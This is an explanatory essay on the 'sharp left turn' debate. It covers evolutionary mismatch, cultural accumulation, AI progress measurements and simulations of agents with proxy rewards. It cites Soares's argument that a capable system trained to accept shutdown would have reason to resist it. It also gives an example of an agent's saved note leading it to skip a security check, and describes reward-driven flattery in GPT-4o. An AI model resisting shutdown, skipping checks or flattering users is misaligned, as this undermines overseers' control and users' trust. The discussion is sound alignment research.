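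Someone who made the dish reported that it was surprisingly good, so the aliens would have been right about the general kind of food. A developer who knows what a system's training rewarded may be able to make similarly good predictions. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm the unpredicted details can do.

### What research on diet shows

Evolutionary mismatch occurs when a trait that served an organism well in the environment where it evolved serves it worse in a new one. Diet and obesity are among the best-studied human examples. *Effects of Traditional and Western Environments on Prevalence of Type 2 Diabetes in Pima Indians in Mexico and the U.S.* (Schulz, Bennett and colleagues, 2006) compared two closely related populations. Type 2 diabetes affected 6.9 per cent of the Mexican Pima, who lived mostly by traditional farming, and 38 per cent of the Pima in Arizona. Obesity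 was also much rarer among the Mexican Pima.

The Pima lived in different places from birth, so the comparison fits Pope's description of separate training runs. A study of the Turkana, a herding people in Kenya, also included people who had moved. Lea, Martins and colleagues (2020), in *Urbanization and market integration have strong, nonlinear effects on cardiometabolic health in the Turkana*, found that Turkana who had moved to cities had worse heart and metabolic health than those who still herded animals, partly because they ate more refined carbohydrates. Being born in a city predicted worse health independently of where a person lived as an adult. The mismatch therefore seems to come both from encountering the city as an adult and from growing up there. However, the study measured physical health, which is only indirect evidence of what people learned to want.

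*Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain* (Hall, Ayuketah et al., 2019) reports an experiment in which twenty adults lived in a research hospital for four weeks. They spent two weeks on ultra-processed food and two on unprocessed food, in random order, and could eat as much as they liked. The researchers matched the meals on offer for calories, sugar, fat, salt and fibre. People ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kilograms, and they lost the same amount on the unprocessed diet. Two weeks is too short to count as a new upbringing, so this result is closer to one trained system responding to different inputs. Pope's objection therefore does not cover every kind of mismatch.

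The experiment also showed that much of the old system still works. Nobody told the volunteers to eat less on the unprocessed diet, but they followed their appetites and lost weight. Outside the hospital, hunger still makes people eat before they are in danger, a liking for sweetness helps newborns accept milk, and a dislike of bitterness keeps toddlers away from some poisons. People who love ice cream still get full and stop eating it. Much of the harm from obesity also comes after people have had their children, so obesity reduces health more than it reduces genetic fitness.

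### Whether new training runs are reassuring

Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Pope that the argument about separate runs is not very reassuring. If modern people differ from their ancestors because they learn from scratch, then a system's goals must depend heavily on its data, its training conditions and how capable it is while it learns. Developers will change all of these as they train stronger systems, so a good result from one run does not guarantee one from the next.

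Pope found this baffling, because something has to determine a system's goals. Developers influence those goals only through the data, the conditions and the learning algorithm. If two companies with opposite intentions ran exactly the same training, they would get the same model. It is therefore neither surprising nor alarming that a system's goals depend on the details of its training.

Pope is right about where goals come from, but Mowshowitz was asking whether developers will know which details to get right. Controlling the details helps developers only if they understand the effects. Parents, similarly, choose much of what their children experience and are often surprised by how their children turn out. Mowshowitz later accepted that he had misread part of Pope's argument, but he still expected large and rapid changes in both learning algorithms and data.

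Another part of Pope's answer is more persuasive. Suppose learners do what their rewards taught them, without any strange side effects. This would be good news for AI developers, who choose the rewards. But we would also expect people who grow up surrounded by ice cream and video games to behave very differently from foragers. Human behaviour would therefore have changed even if AI training were easy to control, so the change can't show that it is hard to control. Pope considers the supposition false but closer to the truth than many alignment researchers believe. Mowshowitz leans towards accepting it but is still worried, because he thinks a very capable system could do what its rewards taught it and use its new options in ways nobody wanted.

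### Which description fits current AI

Most language models released in 2025 and 2026 have frozen weights, so each is a single trained system that receives new inputs. Pope says human history lacks this structure. Pope's objection therefore leaves distribution shift as a real problem for AI, but it weakens human history as evidence of how serious the problem is. Direct tests on trained systems, such as the CoinRun experiment with a video-game agent, are better evidence.

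New versions of a model are more like Pope's separate runs. Pope notes that developers train each new AI from scratch, but they sometimes start from an existing model. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, made its January 2025 reasoning model, R1, by further training the base model behind its earlier V3. In either case the new version learns from different data, so its predecessor's good behaviour is evidence about the training method but does not guarantee that the new version will behave well.

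A commenter on *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* is optimistic about this sequence of models because developers gain experience with each generation and can add whatever was missing to the next one's training data, without ever taking a very large step. Byrnes replies, in what he calls an uncharitable reading, that the commenter expects no sharp left turn because there has not been one yet. The commenter does give a reason, but it holds only while the steps stay small and tests reveal the faults.

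Systems that keep learning after release are more like people. In a comment on Pope's essay, Byrnes contrasted the language models of the time with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program whose weights kept improving as it trained against itself. He also described mathematicians who spend a month locked in a building with pens and paper and come out knowing more mathematics. In January 2025, according to *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, public models could still accumulate knowledge only during training or within the text of one session.

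Many AI assistants now partly overcome this limit by saving notes and reading them in later sessions. The weights stay frozen, but one task can affect the next. For example, an agent working on a company's software might write that a security check "always fails and can be skipped". Later sessions may then skip the check even when it has found a real fault. Developers who tested the model before release, without the note, could not have seen this behaviour.

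Some companies also update a model's weights using data from people's everyday use. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes one such system, made by the code editor company Cursor. The model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the company frequently releases new versions, each trained on how users responded to recent suggestions. In Cursor's example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for making no suggestion. A suggestion with a 25 per cent chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.25 × 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 0, so the model should make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent.

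Pope's advice about rewards is more useful for this kind of system because its developers can change the reward within hours. It is also harder to follow, because if programmers often accept code that looks right but contains a hidden fault, the updates will make the model more likely to write such code. OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering. The company withdrew the update within days and said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

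How closely such systems repeat the human case may depend mostly on supervision. *A lens on the sharp left turn* attributes the danger to learning that nobody watches closely. In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that people developing AI already play the role of natural selection, not of an engineer. OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering model is a counterexample, because people noticed what the reward had produced and reversed it. They could do so because users recognized the flattery. A hidden fault in accepted code would be much harder to catch.

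## The historical record: cultural accumulation and sudden gains in capability

Proponents of the evolutionary argument also cite how quickly people gained power over their surroundings. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, but farming is only about 12,000 years old and steam-powered industry less than 300. These changes came too quickly for people to have evolved adaptations to factories or moon landings. People who predict a sharp left turn expect AI systems to gain abilities in a similar burst.

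### The claim in full

Soares predicts that some team's AI will start to work well far outside its training. He expects it to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology so thoroughly that it can threaten the whole world more or less on its own. He thinks it will probably not need training for its most skilled feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection against bad rocket engineers. He also predicts that the system's alignment will fail to carry over when its abilities increase sharply.

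His evidence for the leap is that humans easily outperform other animals on measures like airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. He says the curves for such measures bent sharply because of this one new species.

Soares thinks that training corrects mistaken beliefs more reliably than unintended goals, and that becoming more capable gives a system reasons to discard its restraints. For example, a system trained to accept shutdown has a reason to resist it, because it can't achieve its goals once it is switched off. Soares therefore expects the alignment that training produced to weaken as a system becomes more capable.

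Soares accepts that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could cause a sharp left turn, but that is not what he means. He points out that humans became far more capable than other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

### Pope's explanation of the human case

Pope argues that human abilities took off because of a peculiar waste in how evolution works. In most species, as he describes it, each generation goes through the same cycle:

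1. Animals are born and learn throughout their lives, in billions of small steps.
2. They die, and everything they learned is lost.
3. Differences in reproduction slightly change the inherited traits of the next generation, which has to start learning from nothing.

Humans go through this cycle too, but they pass some of what they have learned to the next generation through culture. In machine-learning terms, the old provide better training data for the young. On this account, brains had always been fast learners and did not suddenly become much better at learning. Culture finally let the results of that learning build up.

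Pope supports this with a rough calculation. Twenty years is about 631 million seconds, so a brain that makes two updates a second makes about 1.26 billion updates in a generation, while natural selection makes one. If culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, that is still about 126,000 updates, so culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

Only the length of a generation is close to a measured quantity. The update rate and the preserved share are guesses, which Pope presents as conservative. He also treats one brain update as equal to one generation of selection, although he suspects the brain's updates are better.

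We can check the result in bits. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that people add about 2 bits a second to long-term memory. Over 20 years of 16-hour days, that is about 840 million bits, and one part in 10,000 is 84,000 bits. The estimates discussed earlier for how much selection adds per generation included 0.03, 1 and 600 bits. Culture would then be faster than selection by a factor of 2.8 million, 84,000 or 140. Pope's figure is within this range, but the highest of these factors is 20,000 times the lowest.

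The timing is a bigger problem. At 100,000 times the speed of evolution, one 20-year generation of culture equals 2 million years of selection. If culture had worked at that rate since the first *Homo sapiens*, 15,000 generations ago, it would have matched 30 billion years of evolution, and people would surely have had advanced technology long before the last ice age. Either culture preserved a far smaller share of information for most of that time, or preserved information does not translate directly into power over the world.

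### Whether animals lose what they learn

Critics say that Pope's account is wrong about animals. Parents influence their young through teaching, imitation, hormones, microbes and changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. Monkeys also have mirror neurons, which respond both when a monkey does something and when it watches another do the same. These make up about a tenth of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex. The critics infer that monkeys have plenty of capacity to copy their parents. They find it suspicious that animals would not use such a large advantage when they already had the means to exploit it.

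Experiments show that some of what an animal learns can outlast it because other animals learn from it. In 2024, researchers reported that bumblebees had learned to open a two-step puzzle box by watching trained bees, although no untrained bee had opened it alone. In an earlier experiment with pairs of homing pigeons, researchers repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird with a new one, and the pairs' routes became more direct over several replacements. Wild chimpanzee communities also differ in dozens of habits, including how they use tools.

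However, no animal tradition has kept growing as human technology has. Mirror neurons are weak evidence that animals can pass on much of what they learn, because the monkeys that have them rarely copy new actions. Pope's supporters can therefore correct his account to say that animals pass on some learning but do not accumulate improvements.

Simple arithmetic shows how both can be true. Suppose that each generation discovers 10 useful techniques and that a share *r* of everything it knows reaches the next generation. The number of known techniques then levels off at

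10/(1 − *r*)

The total levels off at 20 if *r* is 0.5, at 100 if *r* is 0.9, and at 1,000 if *r* is 0.99. If nothing is lost, it grows forever. A species that passes on half of its knowledge therefore has traditions, but its knowledge does not keep accumulating. Raising *r* from 0.9 to 0.99 makes copying only a tenth more effective but multiplies the stock of techniques by ten.

This supports Pope's argument by explaining why animal traditions did not lead to technology. But it also weakens his reassurance that larger or more efficient AI systems will improve smoothly. He says improvements to individual human brains had smooth effects, and that this is what we need to know to predict AI. In the example, though, a smooth improvement in copying has a small effect at first and then a huge one.

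The critics also offer other explanations of the human case. One is that culture became a second evolutionary process. Ideas vary and spread from brain to brain much faster than genes do, and people discovered fire, language and trade through this process. Another is that humans were lucky. The critics imagine a world in which repeating one exact 128-bit phrase gives a person a 50 per cent reproductive advantage. People could have all the capacity they needed to pass on the phrase, but nobody would gain the advantage until someone found it by chance.

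We can't choose between these explanations by looking at modern children. They are much better than young chimpanzees at learning from others, but thousands of generations of living with culture would have favoured children who learn this way, however the process began. Pope concludes that if we understand the mechanism, and it does not apply to AI, then we can learn nothing from human history about the speed of AI progress, but the critics deny that we understand the mechanism.

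### What archaeology adds

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich defends a version of the culture explanation in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that people depend on a shared store of know-how that no individual could reinvent. European explorers stranded in the Arctic or the Australian interior often died in places where local people lived well, though the explorers were no less intelligent.

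Henrich also proposed that the size of this store depends on how many people can learn from one another. Most learners copy a complicated skill imperfectly, so a group needs many learners for a few of them to match or improve on the best teacher. His main example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia 10,000 to 12,000 years ago. Its few thousand inhabitants later stopped making bone tools and eating fish. Other researchers dispute this explanation, arguing that the Tasmanians may have stopped because they no longer needed bone tools or fish.

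The archaeological record shows that passing on skills was not enough to produce rapid progress. People began making stone hand axes about 1.76 million years ago and kept making them in much the same form for more than a million years. Later, *Homo sapiens* went through 96 per cent of its history before anyone farmed. Larger populations, a stable climate, writing and specialized trades probably all contributed to the faster progress that followed.

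This record supports Pope in one respect. Brains were already about as large as ours 300,000 years ago, so a sudden change in the brain is a poor explanation for the technology of the past few centuries. The record also counts against how Soares describes the curves. The curves for human airspeed and altitude did not bend upwards when the species appeared, because people first flew in balloons in 1783, after more than 99.9 per cent of human history had passed.

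Soares can reply that 300,000 years is brief by evolutionary standards. Whether a change is sudden depends on who has to respond to it. The 12,000 years since farming began are only about 600 generations, which gave selection little time to adjust human desires, though people had hundreds of lifetimes to notice what was changing. In AI, developers have to respond, so whether a gain is sudden depends on how much a system improves between one thorough test and the next.

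### Whether AI development could repeat it

For AI to take a sharp left turn in the way humans did, Pope says, a developer would have to do three things:

1. Deliberately create an obvious inner learner whose own objective does not mention human values.
2. Give this learner about a billion times as much optimization power as the outer process that shapes it.
3. Let it run without any supervision, limits or intervention from the outer process.

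Pope thinks that training millions of small models and deleting them would be a terrible plan, even for a developer who cared only about capability. The most effective known use of a computing budget is to train one big model. Research systems with two levels of learning have used tens of times more computation in the inner level than in the outer level, not a billion times more.

Developers usually start each new model from scratch, which wastes the training of earlier ones. But new models use much more computation than old ones, so the waste is limited. If each model uses ten times as much computation as the one before, the newest one uses nine times as much as all the earlier ones combined. Pope concludes that AI research has no untapped source of capability gains like the one culture gave humans.

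Reasoning models have made this conclusion less certain. In a 2025 exchange about Pope's essay, one reader suggested that very long chains of reasoning on hard problems come close to meeting all three conditions. The model works for a long time on its own, and training may check only the final answer.

Another participant saw two differences. Training can change a model based on what it wrote while reasoning, whereas selection has no access to what an animal saw or thought. A reasoning model also starts with the ideas about human values it acquired in pretraining, and keeps them when a chain of reasoning ends. The participant expected developers to replace written reasoning with internal representations that people can't read, which would weaken the first difference.

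The scale is also different. If a model writes 50,000 tokens on a problem before its weights change, and each token counts as one step, the inner process takes 50,000 steps for every outer one. By Pope's count, a brain takes about 25,000 times as many inner steps in a generation. But models will take more inner steps per outer step if they work on longer tasks between updates.

Some critics find the two levels in the AI industry as a whole, where each training run is an inner learner and the outer process is competition between companies that copy whatever scores well. Some companies may do little to supervise a run until it has finished. Defenders of Pope's view reply that no developer will suddenly get 100,000 to a billion times as much computing power as its rivals. The critics answer that a better algorithm could produce a new kind of ability without such an increase.

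Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* gives the most direct answer to Pope. It discusses autonomous learning, in which a system works out new things without anyone supplying the answers. Autonomous learning requires three things: a source of new ideas, a way to select the good ones, and open-ended accumulation, so that later ideas build on earlier ones. Natural selection and science both have all three. In mathematics a computer can check proofs, but in most fields a learner needs what Byrnes calls discernment, an ability to tell which ideas make sense.

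Like Soares, Byrnes worries that such a system would correct its beliefs but not its goals. The essay also presents the opposite case, that alignment carries over to new situations better than abilities do. Byrnes partly reconciles the two by suggesting that the optimistic case assumes people supervise the system closely, while the pessimistic case assumes it has a lot of autonomy. Byrnes ends up mostly pessimistic.

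Autonomous learning would also undermine Pope's claim that AI has no hidden reserve. Saved notes and training on records of past use preserve some of what models work out in conversations, but much of it is still lost, as is most of what animals learn. Nobody knows how much AI systems would gain by keeping the rest, since a lot of it is repetitive, private or wrong.

### How fast AI is improving

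The best-known measure of AI progress is the 50 per cent time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

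*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models have reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The first three rows of the table use doubling times from Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

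| Period | Doubling time in days | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | 210 | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | 135 | 6.5 times |
| METR's estimate of November 2026 | 110 | 10 times |

Progress on this measure is nearly twice as fast as the old average, but the speedup was gradual. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* had already estimated growth of 10 times a year in early 2026, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure does not yet show a slowdown, or any further acceleration during 2026.

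The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but one plausible kind of error could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The same proportional increase in the time horizon is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models are now past the easier range, so a steady doubling time may mean that their ability is growing faster than before.

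Benchmarks may also exaggerate what models can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-based estimates with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the estimated task length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

The change is much sharper on a second measure. OpenAI published the loss of 13 base models (the pretrained models it builds its products on) when predicting code from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token used to rise by about 2 per cent a year and now rises by about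 17 per cent.

The size of this change depends on how one draws the lines. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR estimates it at four to ten times. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear. Two indexes that combine many ability tests show no break at that time.

METR's researchers think the mismatch may arise because models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long reasoning, which loss does not measure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) likewise points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. A sudden drop in loss is therefore not the same as a sudden gain in what the finished systems can do.

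### A sharp left turn or research feedback

Pope describes two ways AI could still progress rapidly, neither of which depends on the comparison with evolution. AI systems could contribute to AI research, with progress accelerating sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. They could also gather their own training data, for example by running fast cycles of biological experiments. Pope considers the second route riskier because the feedback could lead a system away from human values. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human transition, with gains in fewer fields at once and time for experiments along the way.

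So far, the evidence fits this description better than Soares's first prediction. The measured accelerations range from about twofold to tenfold, while Pope's estimate for human culture was 100,000-fold. The gains are also uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers have concentrated their training. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

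Soares did not say when the sharp left turn would come, so slow progress before it cannot refute his prediction. He says he might change his mind if AI passed certain thresholds of ability without such a turn, but he did not specify any in advance. Doing more than a day of skilled software work might be one of them.

The evidence for research feedback comes mostly from one company. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR attributes most of the increase to AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent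 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist explains the same trends without much feedback. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to help much with research. If feedback had then caused a second acceleration across the industry, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but they aren't. Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI.

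In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests a similar explanation for OpenAI's loss. OpenAI may have failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, which would bend the curve sharply without any help from AI. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted the Anthropic data and found that they fit a single jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. That would be consistent with some feedback, but less than METR's headline figure implies.

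Even if AI is already speeding up research, the process may not reinforce itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages: more capable AI provides more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. He thinks the recent evidence greatly strengthens the case for the first stage. The second is less certain, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a shortage of it may slow them down.

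The formula for the stock of techniques also roughly describes this loop. Suppose human research improves AI by 10 points a year, and each point of improvement lets AI contribute another *r* points. The total is again 10/(1 − *r*). If *r* is 0.5, progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help, which is about what METR reports for Anthropic. If *r* rises to 0.9, progress is ten times as fast, and if *r* reaches 1, progress in the model has no limit. A shortage of computing power would keep *r* down. Without a shortage, steady improvements in AI's research skills could turn a modest acceleration into an abrupt one, though for a different reason than in human history.

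## Computer experiments with evolved and meta-learned agents

Human evolution happened only once, and nobody can directly inspect the goals it gave people. Two-level simulations can avoid both problems. An outer process, such as artificial evolution, shapes a learner, which then learns for itself during a simulated life. Researchers can repeat this thousands of times. In some designs, the learner's goals are a few numbers, so researchers can read them and compare them with the standard the outer process used to shape the learner.

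The simulated worlds are very small, often a few dozen squares on a grid. They can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how strongly it would affect a large AI system.

### Learning as a guide to evolution

*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) described one of the first such simulations. Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one exact pattern of connections improves its fitness. Each connection has its own gene with three variants, which make the connection, omit it, or leave it to be set by learning. An organism learns by trying random settings for its learnable connections until it finds the right pattern or runs out of trials.

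Without learning, selection cannot favour organisms that are close to the correct pattern, because all but one of the 2²⁰ possible patterns (about a million) are equally useless. Learning gives these organisms an advantage. An organism with ten correct genes and ten undecided ones has 1,024 settings to try, so 1,000 random trials find the right one about 62 per cent of the time. The sooner it succeeds, the more offspring it tends to have. Its offspring do not inherit what it learned, but they can inherit its correct genes. Hinton and Nowlan's populations solved the problem this way after producing far fewer than a million organisms, while evolution without learning never solved it.

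The Baldwin effect is the process in which a behaviour that ancestors had to learn becomes innate. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, point out that the original simulation of it showed only that selection favours the ability to learn. They ran the simulation until every organism had the same genes. The fully innate pattern took over in 16.7 per cent of runs with learning, compared with an estimated one run in 10 million without it. In the other runs with learning, at least one gene settled on the wrong variant or on the one that leaves the connection to be learned. The selection pressure to make the last few connections innate is weak, because an organism can find them in a handful of trials.

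An outer process may therefore leave whatever the learner can easily do to learning, which gives the outer process less control over the result. But this simulation could not have produced an unintended goal, because Hinton and Nowlan assume that an organism recognizes the right pattern as soon as it finds it, so its goal matches fitness from the start.

### Agents that inherit their goals

David Ackley and Michael Littman made the goals themselves heritable in a simulation published in 1991. Their agents live on a grid with plants to eat, trees to hide in, walls and carnivores. Each agent has an action network, which chooses its moves and changes through learning, and an evaluation network, which rates its current situation. The agent inherits the evaluation network and keeps it unchanged for life. It becomes more likely to repeat a move if the rating rises afterward, and less likely if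 the rating falls.

The evaluation network thus has the same role as the brain's reward circuits, and nobody specifies what it should favour. An agent learns to approach whatever its inherited network rates highly, so one whose network favours nearby plants will probably eat well, and one whose network favours nearby carnivores will probably leave few offspring.

Ackley and Littman reported that populations with both inheritance and learning lasted longest, but they gave no statistical tests and left out many details. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the simulation and ran 4,000 trials of each version. Each trial ended when every agent was dead or after 2,000 steps.

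| Version | Mean survival in steps |
|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Agents that combined evolution and learning survived longest, but only 6 per cent longer than agents that used learning alone. Evolution alone did worse than moving at random, perhaps because 2,000 steps gave it too little time. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of adjustable rules, survival rose to 1,277 steps with both processes, 1,149 with learning only and 1,013 with evolution only. Results in this field often depend on such details. Pagliuca (2023), in *Learning and evolution*, notes that researchers still disagree after more than three decades about when learning helps an evolutionary search, and finds that the answer depends partly on how noisy learning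 and selection are.

Researchers also cannot tell from survival times what the agents' evaluation networks rated highly. To find out, they could inspect the evolved ratings and then change the agents' world, for example by making the plants poisonous. Agents that rated plants highly would keep learning to approach them, because their ratings cannot change during their lives. This would closely parallel the human taste for sugar.

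### Why the best reward can differ from fitness

A different approach is to ask which goals an outer process *should* give a learner. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, define the optimal reward function as

r* = the r that maximizes E[F(h)]

Here r is a reward function, h is the full history of an agent that learns from r, F(h) is the resulting fitness, and E is the average over the environments the agent might be born into. The agent tries to get reward, while the outer process scores it only by fitness.

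Singh and colleagues tested whether fitness itself is the best reward for producing fitness. Their agent lives in a world of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. It gains one unit of fitness each time it eats and none for drinking, but it can't eat while it is thirsty. After a drink, it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The positions of the food and water differ from one life to the next, so the agent has to learn them.

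Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a fixed reward to every combination of hunger and thirst. The table shows the one that led to the most eating over a life of 75,000 steps.

| Agent's state | Fitness gained | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Just fed and thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Just fed, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

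The best reward function penalized thirst, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. An agent rewarded only for eating gets nothing for a drink until it walks back to the food, so it is slow to learn that drinking is useful. If thirst is penalized, the agent learns this at once. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one included such a penalty, and the ideal size was 0.04. When the penalty was too large, agents avoided thirst but did not eat often enough.

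The table also gives a meal twice as much reward if the agent becomes thirsty straight afterwards, even though both kinds of meal add the same fitness. This mismatch probably made little difference because the agent could not control when its thirst returned, so there was little selection pressure to remove it. It might matter if the agent could control its thirst.

### A bird that prefers novelty to worms

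*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes an experiment with a much larger gap between reward and fitness. A simulated bird searches three dead-end corridors for a worm, which it can see only when on the same square. Whenever it eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

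The reward has two parts, one for having just eaten and one for novelty. The novelty part is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The search could give each part any weight, and the best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for novelty. Birds with these weights ate 409 worms on average. Birds rewarded only for eating ate about one worm, and birds that moved at random ate 61.

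The birds rewarded only for eating did badly because they planned as if what they could see at the moment was all they needed to know. They kept expecting worms where they had found them before, and so got stuck. The novelty reward made up for this by sending them through all the corridors.

The published weights can also be used to predict how the best bird would behave in a new environment where one square always held a worm. Staying there and eating would earn it 0.147 per step, because a repeated action has no novelty. An action it had not taken for ten steps would earn 0.989 × 0.9 = 0.89, six times as much. The bird would therefore leave unlimited food to wander through empty corridors, while a bird rewarded only for eating would stay and eat. A successful search for fitness would have produced an agent rewarded mostly for novelty, and this would reduce its fitness only when the environment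 changed.

A proxy can also help when circumstances change. In another of these experiments, the agent can open two boxes, but they contain no food during the first half of its life. The best of 54,000 reward functions made opening boxes rewarding in itself. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening the boxes, then started eating as soon as food appeared. Agents rewarded only for food had to learn about the boxes first. But the search had tested the reward functions on lives that included this change, so the result does not show that a proxy will help with changes the outer process never covered.

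### What the optimal rewards imply for AI

Singh and colleagues explain that such rewards compensate for an agent's limits, such as a short life or poor information. An agent with unlimited time and a learning method that always found the best behaviour would need only a reward for fitness. They quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who reached a similar conclusion about people. Someone who fully understood how the world works would leave the most descendants by simply wanting descendants, but it helps everyone else to want food and sex.

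This supports the evolutionary argument in one respect. Singh and colleagues found these rewards through a systematic search, not by simulating mutation and inheritance, so the advantage of a proxy does not come from the crudeness of natural selection. If gradient descent shaped the reward of a limited inner learner, it would likewise favor a reward that differs from its own objective.

But the result applies only to systems that keep learning from an internal reward after the outer process has shaped them. A language model with frozen weights does not obviously do this, although it might do something similar during a long chain of reasoning. A proxy reward also helps less as the learner improves, and AI developers can replace it if they notice that a more capable system no longer needs it.

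### Agents that learn how to learn

Gradient descent can also be the outer process. In meta-learning, developers train a system on many related tasks so that it becomes better at learning new ones. Two groups, led by Jane Wang and Yan Duan, independently applied this to reinforcement learning in 2016. Their agents were networks with memory that received their previous action and reward as part of their input. The outer training adjusted the weights to increase the total reward over many tasks. After the researchers froze the weights, the agents could still learn new tasks by changing what they held in memory.

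Suppose an agent can play two slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. It has to try both, remember the results and gradually favour the better one. Nobody gave the trained networks a rule for this, but they performed about as well as algorithms that mathematicians had designed for the problem. They also picked up assumptions from their training tasks. In one of Wang's experiments, one machine's chance of paying out was always 1 minus the other's, and the agent learned to treat a loss on one machine as evidence that the other was more likely to pay out. It would draw the wrong conclusion from a loss if the machines' chances were unrelated.

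These agents show that gradient descent can create an inner learner whose method nobody designed. They provide much less evidence about inner misalignment, because an agent's good performance does not reveal what it is pursuing. For example, Duan's group also trained agents to find a target in a maze. Such an agent could be trying to reach the target or to receive a high number on its reward input, since the two always went together in training. An experimenter could test which it pursues by placing the target in one corner of a new maze and giving the agent the high number when it reaches a different corner.

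Another method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), looks for starting weights from which a model can learn a new task in a few steps of ordinary gradient descent. To find them, it computes how each starting weight affects the error after the inner learning has finished. Hinton and Nowlan explain that biology can't easily do anything like this, because an organism would have to work backwards through learning and growth to find the genetic change that would encode a learned skill. A gradient-based outer process can thus use information about how its learners learn, whereas natural selection responds only to how many offspring they leave.

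Pope cites a later paper, *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, which achieved about the same performance as MAML with almost all, and sometimes all, of the inner computation removed. The starting weights already contained most of what the new tasks required. A system designed with two levels may therefore depend very little on the inner one, which would give that level less opportunity to develop its own goals.

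This conclusion does not extend to every task. Many of the tests involved sorting pictures into a few categories after seeing a handful of examples, and the new categories resembled those used in training. With the slot machines, however, an agent that forgot every result could never find out which machine was better. Inner learning probably matters most when a system has to discover something its training could not have taught it, as in much scientific research.

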